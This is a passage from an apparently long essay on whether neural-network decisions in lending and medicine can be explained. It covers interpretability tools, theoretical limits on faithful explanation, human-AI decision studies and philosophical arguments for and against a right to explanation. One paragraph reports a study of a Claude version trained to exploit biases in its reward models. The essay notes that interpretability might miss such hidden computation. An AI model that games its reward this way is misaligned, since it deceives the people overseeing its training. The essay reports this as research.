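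Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment did not test what the team claimed. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better detector, because there was no strong reason to expect a detector built from a few concepts to handle unfamiliar requests better. A DeepMind researcher answered that the decision rested on several failures, including this one, and that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept that only resembles what people mean by harmful intent. An autoencoder could then identify the model's concept correctly and still do badly on human labels.

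That last objection is a good defence of autoencoders as a way to study models, but it doesn't help an organisation that has to explain a decision in human terms. If the model's nearest equivalent to "unsettled income" also covers part-time students and people who move house often, the lender will mislead applicants by giving "unsettled income" as the reason.

The two sides partly agreed about autoencoders. Marks accepted another participant's description of them as a way to make partial sense of a model's activity, similar to methods that sort data into clusters. Smith and colleagues found them useful for debugging. Using the features, they quickly found that harmful and harmless examples in their data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether the text ended in a bracket. They corrected this before the final comparison, which may have helped the probes.

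The probe's success isn't an explanation either, because a probe can show that information about harmful intent is present in a layer, but not that the model used it. If the lender's supplier found that a probe could detect an applicant's ethnicity from the model's activity, it would have reason to investigate. To find out whether the model used that information, the supplier would still need to change the activity and see whether the score changed.

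### Reading a model's activity as words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers, introduces a different way to read internal activity, called the Jacobian lens. It is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens measures how a pattern of activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, and produces a list of the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*).

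The researchers call the set of such patterns the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of the model's middle layers. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Changing these patterns also affects how well Claude does certain tasks, so the patterns are more than a by-product.

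The lens is attractive for explanations because its output is already in words. If "unstable" appeared in the J-space as the model read about the applicant's new job, researchers would have a promising idea to test. But according to Anthropic, the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. So if a score came from a simple association, that association might not appear in the J-space. The lens also averages over many contexts, so its reading of a pattern might be wrong for a particular letter.

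*J-Space*, an independent explanation of the lens on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Outsiders can therefore try the lens themselves and check the method more easily, but a small example cannot show how often it fails on loan letters or patient records.

Researchers have also asked models to describe their internal activity in ordinary language. Lindsey's introspection experiments and the training study by Li and colleagues showed that these descriptions are often wrong, even on narrow, artificial tasks. The lender would need to know how often they are wrong on its own task before using one in a refusal letter.

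### What a bank or hospital could obtain today

Anthropic's researchers can trace how Claude produces an answer, change its features and run it again. They can also look for problems that do not show in its answers. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude trained to exploit known biases in the models that score answers during training. One of these biases favoured adding an unrequested rhyme after a poem. Suppressing the features for these biases reduced the chance that Claude would begin such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The researchers warned that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

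A bank or hospital that rents a closed model normally receives only its output. Without the parameters or the internal activity, its staff cannot draw an attribution graph and would have to ask the supplier to do it. An organisation that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, may be able to draw the graph itself. In May 2025, Anthropic released free software for doing this on popular open-weight models (Anthropic, 2025). Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive version, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

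| Task | Developer of the model | Organisation running an open-weight model | Customer renting a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the input and compare outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, within any limit on queries |
| Record internal activity | Yes | Yes | Only through the supplier |
| Draw an attribution graph | Yes | Yes, with a suitable transcoder | Only through the supplier |
| Change features and run the model again | Yes | Yes | Only through the supplier |

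The software, *circuit-tracer*, works only with models for which someone has already trained transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues point out that training new ones can be expensive. Existing transcoders might also no longer fit an open model well after an organisation has trained it further on its own records. The DeepMind team's autoencoders, for instance, performed better on chat requests after extra training on conversations.

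Even a willing supplier would be limited by the expert time required. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants a month and an expert needs three hours to trace each letter. The work would take 3,000 hours, or about 19 full-time staff, and at the 2025 success rate only about 250 applicants would get a satisfying account. Most letters are longer than the prompts in Anthropic's estimate, so the hours could be much higher, though better tools may have reduced the time since then. A graph also explains only one piece of output, which is enough for a score of 20, but a two-paragraph medical summary would need many graphs.

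The lender could more realistically ask the supplier to investigate one recurring pattern, such as the penalty for a new job combined with high debt. The supplier's researchers could trace a few dozen letters, suppress the features that seem responsible, and check whether the scores change in other letters too. The lender could then tell later applicants what they found, provided it also tested each applicant's own letter by changing the relevant sentences. This would take days of expert work instead of years, but the lender would have to repeat it whenever the supplier updated the model.

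## Whether a person can explain the conclusion

Even if the supplier's researchers find out why a model penalises a new job, an employee of the lender will have to explain this to the applicant. What he can tell her depends on which explanations are possible, and on how well people understand and use the ones they get.

### A limit on complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all of these conditions at once:

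- The system works in a complex environment, where no short program could produce the right outputs.
- The system performs well.
- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They replace "people can understand it" with "it is short", since nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. Leaving out some small terms, their result is

E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L(X)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)]

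X is an input, and Y is the output that belongs with it, such as the reply a user wants. E stands for the average over all such pairs. The other quantities are measured in bits:

- **Log perplexity**, −log Q(Y | X), shows how badly the model predicts the right output. Q is the probability the model gives to that output. The log perplexity is 0 if the model is certain of it, and 10 if the model gives it one chance in 1,024.
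- **Explanation length**, L(X), is the length of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with X. From this explanation, a computer must be able to work out the probability of every possible output.
- **Conditional Kolmogorov complexity**, C(Y | X), is the length of the shortest program that produces Y when given X.

The inequality holds because a complete explanation can be part of a program that produces the right output, Y. A computer can use the explanation to calculate the model's probabilities. It then needs only about −log Q(Y | X) more bits to identify Y, because likely outputs can have short codes. The explanation and the code together produce Y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so.

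Suppose an output has a complexity of 8,000 bits and the model's log perplexity for it is 1,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least about 7,000 bits, or 1,000 characters of plain text. If the model predicted the output better, the explanation would have to be longer.

A thousand characters is only a paragraph, so the limit is weak for a single short output. An output's complexity cannot be much greater than its length, because a program can print it. The limit becomes severe for very long outputs, or when one explanation has to cover thousands of outputs.

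The theorem applies to explanations of single outputs, but its limit for a loan refusal is almost zero, because a tiny program can print "refused". Even for the whole loan network, the four printed scores are a completely faithful explanation by this definition, because they give the output for every possible application.

But they don't explain why the network subtracts 10 points for a new job, and the definition doesn't require them to. Suzuki and Wang point out that one could count the numbers inside the network as part of its output. The same inequality would then also limit explanations of its internal workings.

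Large language models are much harder to explain completely. Their code and parameters are a complete explanation, but are far too long for anyone to read. A shorter complete explanation might exist, but the length of the shortest one, its Kolmogorov complexity, can't be computed in general. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), which uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure explanations, also acknowledges this. Suzuki and Wang therefore only hypothesize that real tasks are complex. Their evidence is that no one could generate text well enough before large language models existed.

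They conclude that developers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a particular use, and that rules for AI should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This is sensible advice for large models, although the theorem covers only complete faithfulness and does not rule out nearly complete explanations. It leaves open whether incomplete explanations help the people who receive them.

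### Simple models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In the experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

The model was a weighted sum, like the lender's points card. Each participant saw a version that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, with the weights either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

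For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw a model that used two facts and showed its weights were best at guessing the predictions. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than participants whose model used eight facts and hid its weights. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

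The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Too much information may have distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that some apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

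The simple, visible model therefore passed the prediction test but made errors harder to spot. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and an experienced loan officer might notice an odd application without help.

### Pooled results from many experiments

A single experiment on apartments can't show whether explanations help in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

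The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations so they could compare experiments that measured accuracy, error or quality. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, which gives little reason to expect that adding one will reliably improve decisions. Explanations may still help in some cases, because the experiments varied greatly and a good explanation in one could offset a bad one in another.

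Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI also reached 73%, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, an employee who knows little about credit risk will struggle to recognise a bad refusal, even with an explanation.

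The same researchers have since studied generative AI and found a more favourable result for explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and the improvement was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

The new finding may partly reflect which experiments included explanations, since those experiments may also have used better models or easier tasks. The researchers say this part of their analysis can't establish causes. Their agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage.

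The comparison with people working alone also doesn't show whether the explanation helps. If employees who get a score with an explanation do better than those who get neither, the score could account for all of the improvement. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers have to give everyone the same AI answers and explain them only to some people.

### Explanations written by language models

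*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 320 people. Each participant read 20 descriptions of real individuals and judged whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o had predicted the answer in every case and was right about 70% of the time.

In one study, some participants saw only a model's prediction, while others also read an explanation the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right. But people followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came from cases where the model was wrong.

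Persuasive writing brought no advantage. Participants took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations. Of those who read persuasive explanations, 22.5% did better than the model, as did 23.8% of those who read extremely persuasive ones, compared with 30% of those who saw only the prediction. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that persuasion does harm.

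People can like an explanation, and even learn from it, without making better decisions. Marusich and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues that turned SHAP results into short stories. General readers found the stories more convincing than the SHAP results alone in 93% of cases, and their understanding of the model tended to improve greatly. But the stories did not affect whether readers' decisions agreed with the model's.

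The length of an explanation also affects how much people believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people saw questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Some read long explanations, some short ones, and some only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

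Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To measure this ability, the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and checked how often participants were more confident in the right one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read long explanations scored 54%, and people who read only a single sentence scored 57%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

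The models' ordinary explanations left out useful information about how likely their answers were to be right. The probabilities the models gave to their answers scored between 75% and 78% on the same test, while people who read the explanations scored about 59% or 60%. People's judgements of the models' answers improved when the researchers selected cases in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, but people's own answers to the questions did not improve.

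These experiments used older models and mostly non-specialist participants, so trained staff might be harder to mislead. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found a similar rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy, although their judges were language models instead of people.

In the study of human readers mentioned earlier, however, models' explanations of their own answers helped people predict what those models would do. The employee can therefore learn something true about the model from an explanation and still become more willing to accept its mistakes.

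### Which sentences mattered

An employee who has the model's full reasoning text might hope to work out which parts led to the score. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took reasoning texts that two open models had written for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the removed one.

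Eighty people, all with university degrees, then answered 50 questions about these texts. Each question marked a sentence and asked which of four earlier ones had influenced it. Participants also saw what the sentence would have become without the influential one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

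In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model had to work out how far he runs in a week. Readers had to say what had led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made a difference, but removing the obvious choice, an earlier sentence giving that distance, did not.

This example also shows a limit of the test, which measured whether removing a sentence changed the model's next step. Without that sentence, the model started its calculation differently, but it might well have reached the same total. Readers may have been thinking about which sentences the solution logically needed, and those are not always the ones that change the next step.

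Even so, the result gives the employee reason to be careful. If a reasoning text about the loan begins with a general remark on caution and then discusses the debt, he will probably assume that the debt explains the score. The lender can only find out whether it does by removing or changing parts of the text and running the model again.

### How well people explain their own choices

The employee may also have to explain his own decision, for example if he reads the file, considers the score and refuses the loan himself. This is not necessarily easier, even if he remembers his reasons.

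Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can explain how they reached their conclusions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* cites a 1977 article by Nisbett and Wilson, "Telling more than we can know". They argued that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their judgements and, when asked to explain them, give a cause that seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Researchers who plant hints for language models use much the same method.

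In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected when the experiment ended, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some people gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected, so those reasons could not have led to their choice. Others mentioned features that the photograph in their hand didn't have, perhaps because they were remembering their real choice.

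*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the reasons people gave for swapped choices with the reasons they gave for real ones, and found no significant difference in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. A listener therefore had little chance of telling an invented reason from a real one by how it sounded.

Researchers have since repeated the effect with other kinds of choices, including moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms, as *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from behaviour and pupil size that some participants can detect a swap without mentioning it.

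The experiments show that people can give sincere reasons for a choice they never made, but not that people usually invent their reasons. Attraction to a stranger's face is also hard to put into words, while a loan officer may have followed a written policy and done a calculation that others can check. The officer's account is more reliable when it is based on such records than when it is based on an impression of the applicant.

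He could make it more reliable by writing down his own assessment before he sees the score. That assessment might still be mistaken about his motives, but he couldn't have invented it to fit the network's answer. In the third apartment experiment, people who made their own estimates first also seemed better able to correct the model.

### Explaining, justifying and repeating

When the refused applicant asks "Why?", the employee can answer in three ways. He can explain how the network reached its conclusion, justify the refusal on grounds that don't depend on the network, or repeat text that a model generated. All three may sound like reasons, but each needs different evidence.

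| What the employee does | What he might tell her | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explains | "You scored 20. Without the debt you would have scored 60, and with an older job 30." | Her application, the same version of the network, and the results of two further runs |
| Justifies | "Borrowers with debts like yours have missed payments too often for us to lend." | Repayment records and a rule about how much risk is acceptable |
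| Repeats | "The system wrote that your debt was a serious risk and your new job an encouraging sign." | The saved text |

For the changes they cover, these scores pass all three tests of a meaningful explanation: they are faithful, they help her predict the result, and they help her contest it. Anyone with access to the right version of the network can obtain them, and the employee only has to report them correctly. But he can't learn from them why a new job counts against someone in debt.

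A person can justify a neural network's conclusion without being able to explain how the network reached it. Suppose a lender's oldest records include 400 people with high debt and established jobs, of whom 120, or 30%, missed payments, compared with 5% of borrowers without high debt. An employee who knows nothing about the network can use these records to defend the lender's caution about debt.

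He can't defend the extra penalty for a new job so easily. Suppose the records include only eight people with both high debt and a new job, and four of them missed payments. That is 50%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. If 100 of 200 such borrowers had missed payments, the range would be about 43% to 57%, and the lender would have good evidence of a higher risk.

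The lender's refusals make this problem worse. Whether it uses the points card or the network, the lender refuses everyone with high debt, so it gets no new repayment records for people like this applicant. It may never find out whether the penalty is right unless it lends to some of them or gets records from elsewhere.

In this case the penalty doesn't change the decision, because she needed 45 points and would have scored only 30 without it. The employee can therefore justify the refusal by her debt alone and admit that he can't justify the 10-point penalty. But he couldn't justify refusing an applicant whose score fell just below 45 because of such a penalty.

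A justification can support a decision without explaining how it was made. The repayment records would support the refusal just as well if the network had based its score on something irrelevant, such as the formatting of her letter. If the employee presented the records as the reasons for the score, he would be guessing. A good justification would also fail the legal tests described earlier, which require an account of the procedure actually applied or the factors actually scored.

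A conclusion can also have an explanation but no good justification. The hospital model that rated asthma patients as less likely to die had a simple and faithful explanation, but doctors could not have justified treating those patients as low-risk. A loan applicant needs the explanation to find out what the lender did, and the justification to judge whether the lender should have done it.

Repeating a generated text takes the least work and gives the least information. The sentence about her job is false, and the employee would need the results of the same tests before he could vouch for any of the text.

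He would also struggle to notice the mistake by reading the text, because it is fluent and mentions two real facts about her. Based on experiments, a long text may make him more confident in the score without helping him judge it. If he then retells the text in his own words, she may reasonably think it is his own judgement, although he has checked nothing.

### What the employee can say in harder cases

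The loan network is unusually easy to explain. If a language model scores letters instead, the employee can still report average scores for altered letters, with the same caution that influences the lender hasn't tested may also affect the score.

A loan officer who makes the decision himself has to explain both the network's score and his use of it. Tests of the network show what affected the score, but only he can say how much he relied on it, and his memory of this may be wrong. A note written before he saw the score would help. If he had already written that he would refuse the loan because of the applicant's debt, he could say with some confidence that the network had not changed his mind.

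For longer outputs, justification is often more practical than explanation. Suppose a language model summarizes a patient's record in two paragraphs and suggests a diagnosis. A doctor could not explain how the model chose every phrase, and testing even the main claims by altering the record would take many runs. But she can compare the diagnosis with the symptoms and test results, order another test, and tell the patient why she agrees with the diagnosis.

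She is then giving her own reasons for the diagnosis, and they can be good ones whatever happened inside the model. This works only if she has the knowledge and time to check the diagnosis. If the model is better at the task than she is, she may miss its errors or reject its correct answers, as with the people who judged hotel reviews. Finding a sentence in the record that fits the diagnosis gives it some support but doesn't test it, so she also needs to look for findings that would count against it.

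The lender's employee can't check a prediction about missed payments in the same way, because there is nothing to observe until the applicant has had the loan. He can only check the facts in her application and consult the records of similar people. If she asks why her new job cost her 10 points, he can at best answer, "The network gives people with high debt a lower score if they have a new job. We don't know why it learned to do that, and we have had too few borrowers like you to know whether it is right."

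## Whether companies should promise explanations

A company that promised to explain every conclusion its neural network reached would sometimes have to admit that nobody knows why the network learned what it did. Philosophers disagree about whether companies should make such a promise. Supporters mostly appeal to the needs of the people affected. Opponents reply that good results matter more, or that companies can meet those needs in other ways.

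### Explanations as a means of standing up for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a cost that everyone could reasonably accept. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot avoid certain institutions that have power over their lives, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders.
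2. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can make their interests known, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected. She calls these abilities informed self-advocacy.
3. People who don't know the rules, or the reasons for them, cannot do these things properly.
4. Institutions can give explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Institutions therefore owe people explanations.

One of her examples comes from Washington, D.C., which began using a complex model to evaluate teachers in 2009. Some teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and could find no one to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify a measure it couldn't explain.

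One possible objection to the third premise is that people need only evidence that something is wrong. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with that score as his only evidence. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because someone who learns that a feature counted against them often can't tell whether it should have.

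She has two kinds of explanation in mind. One states the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need in order to object. The refused applicant would hear that the lender deducts points for high debt because indebted borrowers miss more payments. The other describes what people generally have to do to get a result, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Neither is an account of a model's calculations, and she distinguishes both from counterfactuals about a model. Even if her argument succeeds, it does not support IBM's older promise to say how and why a system reached each conclusion.

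The fourth premise is the weakest. Vredenburgh admits that simple explanations may be too crude to use and that personal ones may cost too much. She proposes general descriptions of the rules and free expert advisers. She suggests explaining a complex model by describing a simpler one that imitates it, and she considers such explanations cheap. But one of the points cards that imitated the loan network gave a new job 0 points, which would have misled the applicant.

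Vredenburgh argues that when no accurate description is available, an institution should not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to meet its rules, if the stakes are high and the decision harms them or withholds something they are entitled to. She is more lenient about benefits, but notes that American law treats credit more like an entitlement, so on her view the lender may have to give up the network.

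Other philosophers reject the right. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases, including for a specific bureaucratic decision. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* objects that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. That objection is strong against a demand for the model's inner workings but weaker against Vredenburgh, because a lender can state its rule and its reasons whenever it has them. The lender has no good reason for the extra penalty on a new job, and the applicant could fairly use that against the lender.

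### Contesting errors

A less theoretical argument for explanations is that models make mistakes, and a person can correct a mistake in the reasoning behind a decision only if they know that reasoning. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts that disclosing the data is enough for someone to notice a wrong figure or a missing document. But he sees no good substitute for an explanation when the facts are right and the person disputes the conclusion the system drew from them.

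Henin and Le Métayer have suggested a procedure in which the affected person proposes a different rule and the system tries to show that its own rule works better overall. Buijsman replies that with an opaque model nobody knows exactly how the existing rule divides cases, so it is hard to say how the proposed rule differs.

People can contest a model's decision without knowing what happened inside the network. An applicant who learns that she scored 20, and would have scored 30 if she had held her job longer, can ask why a new job should count against her. This is a reason for companies to promise to test the changes a person asks about and report the results accurately, which is a much easier promise to keep than one to explain the mechanism.

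### Respect

Buijsman summarises several philosophers who think explanations matter even when they do not change the outcome. Chan argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis in order to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that a fair procedure lets people speak on their own behalf even when the right result could be reached without hearing them. Lazar argues that the use of power over people must be legitimate as well as beneficial, and that legitimacy requires explanations.

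One argument is that respecting people requires giving them reasons for serious decisions, so an organisation should not make such decisions with a model it cannot explain. This assumes that an organisation cannot give reasons without explaining its model, which is doubtful, since a doctor can have her own good reasons for a diagnosis that software suggested.

The first premise also counts against some explanations. If the lender sends an applicant a fluent but invented reason, it misleads her while appearing to take her seriously. Saying "We don't know why" is more respectful, although she may reasonably reply that the lender should not have relied on a score it can't explain.

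### Robbins's catch-22

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) thinks the principle applies to the wrong thing. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. It would be odd to conclude from this that children must be explicable. Similarly, some decisions, whether made by a person or a machine, require explanations because they can harm people.

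A general promise that "our AI is explainable" would also cover uses where an explanation adds little. When a bank's software flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm the payment. Robbins also describes software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He argues that it cannot cause harm, since a missed case would be no worse than having no software. But he notes a colleague's concern that it could do harm if operators started to treat the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing was wrong.

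His second argument is more ambitious:

1. An explanation gives people control over a decision only if they can tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones.
2. If they already know which reasons are acceptable, programmers can write those reasons into ordinary software.
3. Machine learning is then unnecessary.
4. So an organisation that can make proper use of a model's explanations has no need of the model.

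He concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, and gives refusing a loan as an example.

The second premise is mistaken because a lender can recognise a good reason without knowing how much weight to give it. The lender knows that debt is relevant and height is not, but it may not know whether high debt should lower a score by 20 points or 12. It can learn the weights from past loans and still reject any factor it considers improper. Logistic regression, which FICO used for its credit models, learns weights this way and is a form of machine learning. Robbins omits this option by offering only a choice between opaque networks and hand-written rules.

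Robbins gives the example of software that classifies photographs of moles. It can outperform dermatologists, who also find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like. He sees no need for an explanation because a mole labelled malignant leads only to a biopsy. But a malignant mole labelled harmless may not lead to a biopsy, so a mistake can do serious harm. He is more convincing when he points out that the software did worse on dark skin. Finding that out requires measuring its results on different patients, and an explanation of how it classified one photograph might never have revealed it.

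### London and treatments that work

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, defended accuracy in 2019 by comparing AI with other medical tools:

1. Doctors often rely on treatments that experience or trials have shown to work before anyone knows how they work.
2. Plausible theories about how treatments work have often been wrong, and patients have suffered for it.
3. Less accurate systems miss more disease and lead to more unnecessary tests.
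4. So where medicine understands causes poorly, hospitals should not sacrifice accuracy for explainability.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. By contrast, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

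London argues that the pneumonia model's low risk ratings for asthma patients don't show a need for interpretability, because the ratings were accurate for patients under standard care. He concludes that hospitals should define a system's task precisely and test the system on that task. This is good advice, but hospitals will sometimes define the task badly, and an interpretable model gives them another chance to notice the mistake.

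In reply, Buijsman points out that people can still make poor decisions with help from an accurate system. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people working without the AI (55.5%), because they usually kept their first answer when it disagreed. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate assistant, apparently because they made less effort.

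This shows that London's third premise is incomplete, since a hospital has to test the doctor and the system together. But it doesn't show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in such experiments, although a few explanations designed for particular tasks have reduced overreliance. His case for explanations rests partly on the hope that better methods will help.

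London's argument is also harder to apply to lending. A biopsy can check a cancer diagnosis made from a scan, but a lender gets no repayment records from the people it refuses. Doctors can also usually say why they prescribed lithium to a particular patient, even though they can't say how it works. Medicine is therefore a precedent for using a model without knowing how it works, but not for deciding on a person's application without being able to say why.

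### Krishnan's substitutes

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. In her view, it is one way of achieving other aims, and organisations should look for the best way to achieve each. Buijsman describes three aims that Krishnan considers.

| Aim | Krishnan's substitute | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying belief in an output | Show that the system is reliable | A good average record may not satisfy someone it has judged wrongly |
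| Preventing discrimination | Compare outcomes between groups and correct the model | The comparison does not show whether one person's result was fair |
| Combining the output with human judgement | Know which features the system considered | People given feature scores have decided little better |

The argument is strongest for discrimination. American regulators' rule of thumb for hiring is to look more closely if one group's success rate is no more than 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose the lender applied the same test, and had approved 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 45% from another. Without explaining any individual score, it could calculate that the second rate is 75% of the first and that it should therefore investigate.

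But none of the three substitutes would tell the refused applicant what to change or dispute, and people use explanations for both. Krishnan could reply that testing the network directly would show this without making the network interpretable, and for the loan network she would be right. Asking what each explanation is for, as Krishnan does, is therefore more useful to a company than a general conclusion for or against explainability.

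### Should machines face a stricter test than people?

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that machines should not be held to a stricter standard of transparency than people, while Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that machines should be.

The case for holding AI and people to the same standard is that people cannot fully observe how they reach a judgement either, yet others often have good grounds to trust them. If that trust is acceptable, it seems arbitrary to reject a machine with an equally good record because nobody can see how it works. Peters (2024) makes a similar point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*. Replying to a critic who objected that there is no guarantee AI classified data using only the relevant features, Peters says there is no such guarantee for human scientists either, because irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously.

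London adds that doctors routinely adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that colleagues cannot inspect. He thinks machines are easier to trust in one respect, because their accuracy is easier to test and improve.

Some differences could still justify asking more of machines than of people. A faulty network may affect everyone who applies for a loan, not just the applicants seen by one prejudiced officer. The officer can also be questioned by colleagues and held responsible for the reasons he gives. Buijsman argues that even imperfect human reasons are valuable because other people can judge them. Vredenburgh thinks requirements should be at least as strict for algorithms as for people, partly because she believes algorithms are easier to explain.

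UNESCO's definition of explainability includes understanding how each algorithmic building block contributes to a result. This is a stricter standard than anyone applies to people, since no one expects a loan officer to describe the activity of his neurons, and it is hard to justify for every use. But a lender that uses a neural network can rerun it with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes, which it can't do with an officer who remembers the file. It is reasonable to require this extra test of a machine because it is easy to run and often informative.

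### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build models people can understand, rather than build opaque ones and explain them afterwards. Developers can explain an opaque model with a simpler one that imitates it, but HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* notes that the opaque model still makes the decisions. The explanation is therefore wrong whenever the two models differ.

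Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. Post hoc explanations of an opaque model may be wrong.
2. In high-stakes decisions, a wrong explanation can do serious harm.
3. A readable model can often be just as accurate.
4. Developers should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions where they can.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Buijsman cites several studies, including some on public policy and fraud detection, that found no clear trade-off between the two, although the results depend on how researchers measure explainability.

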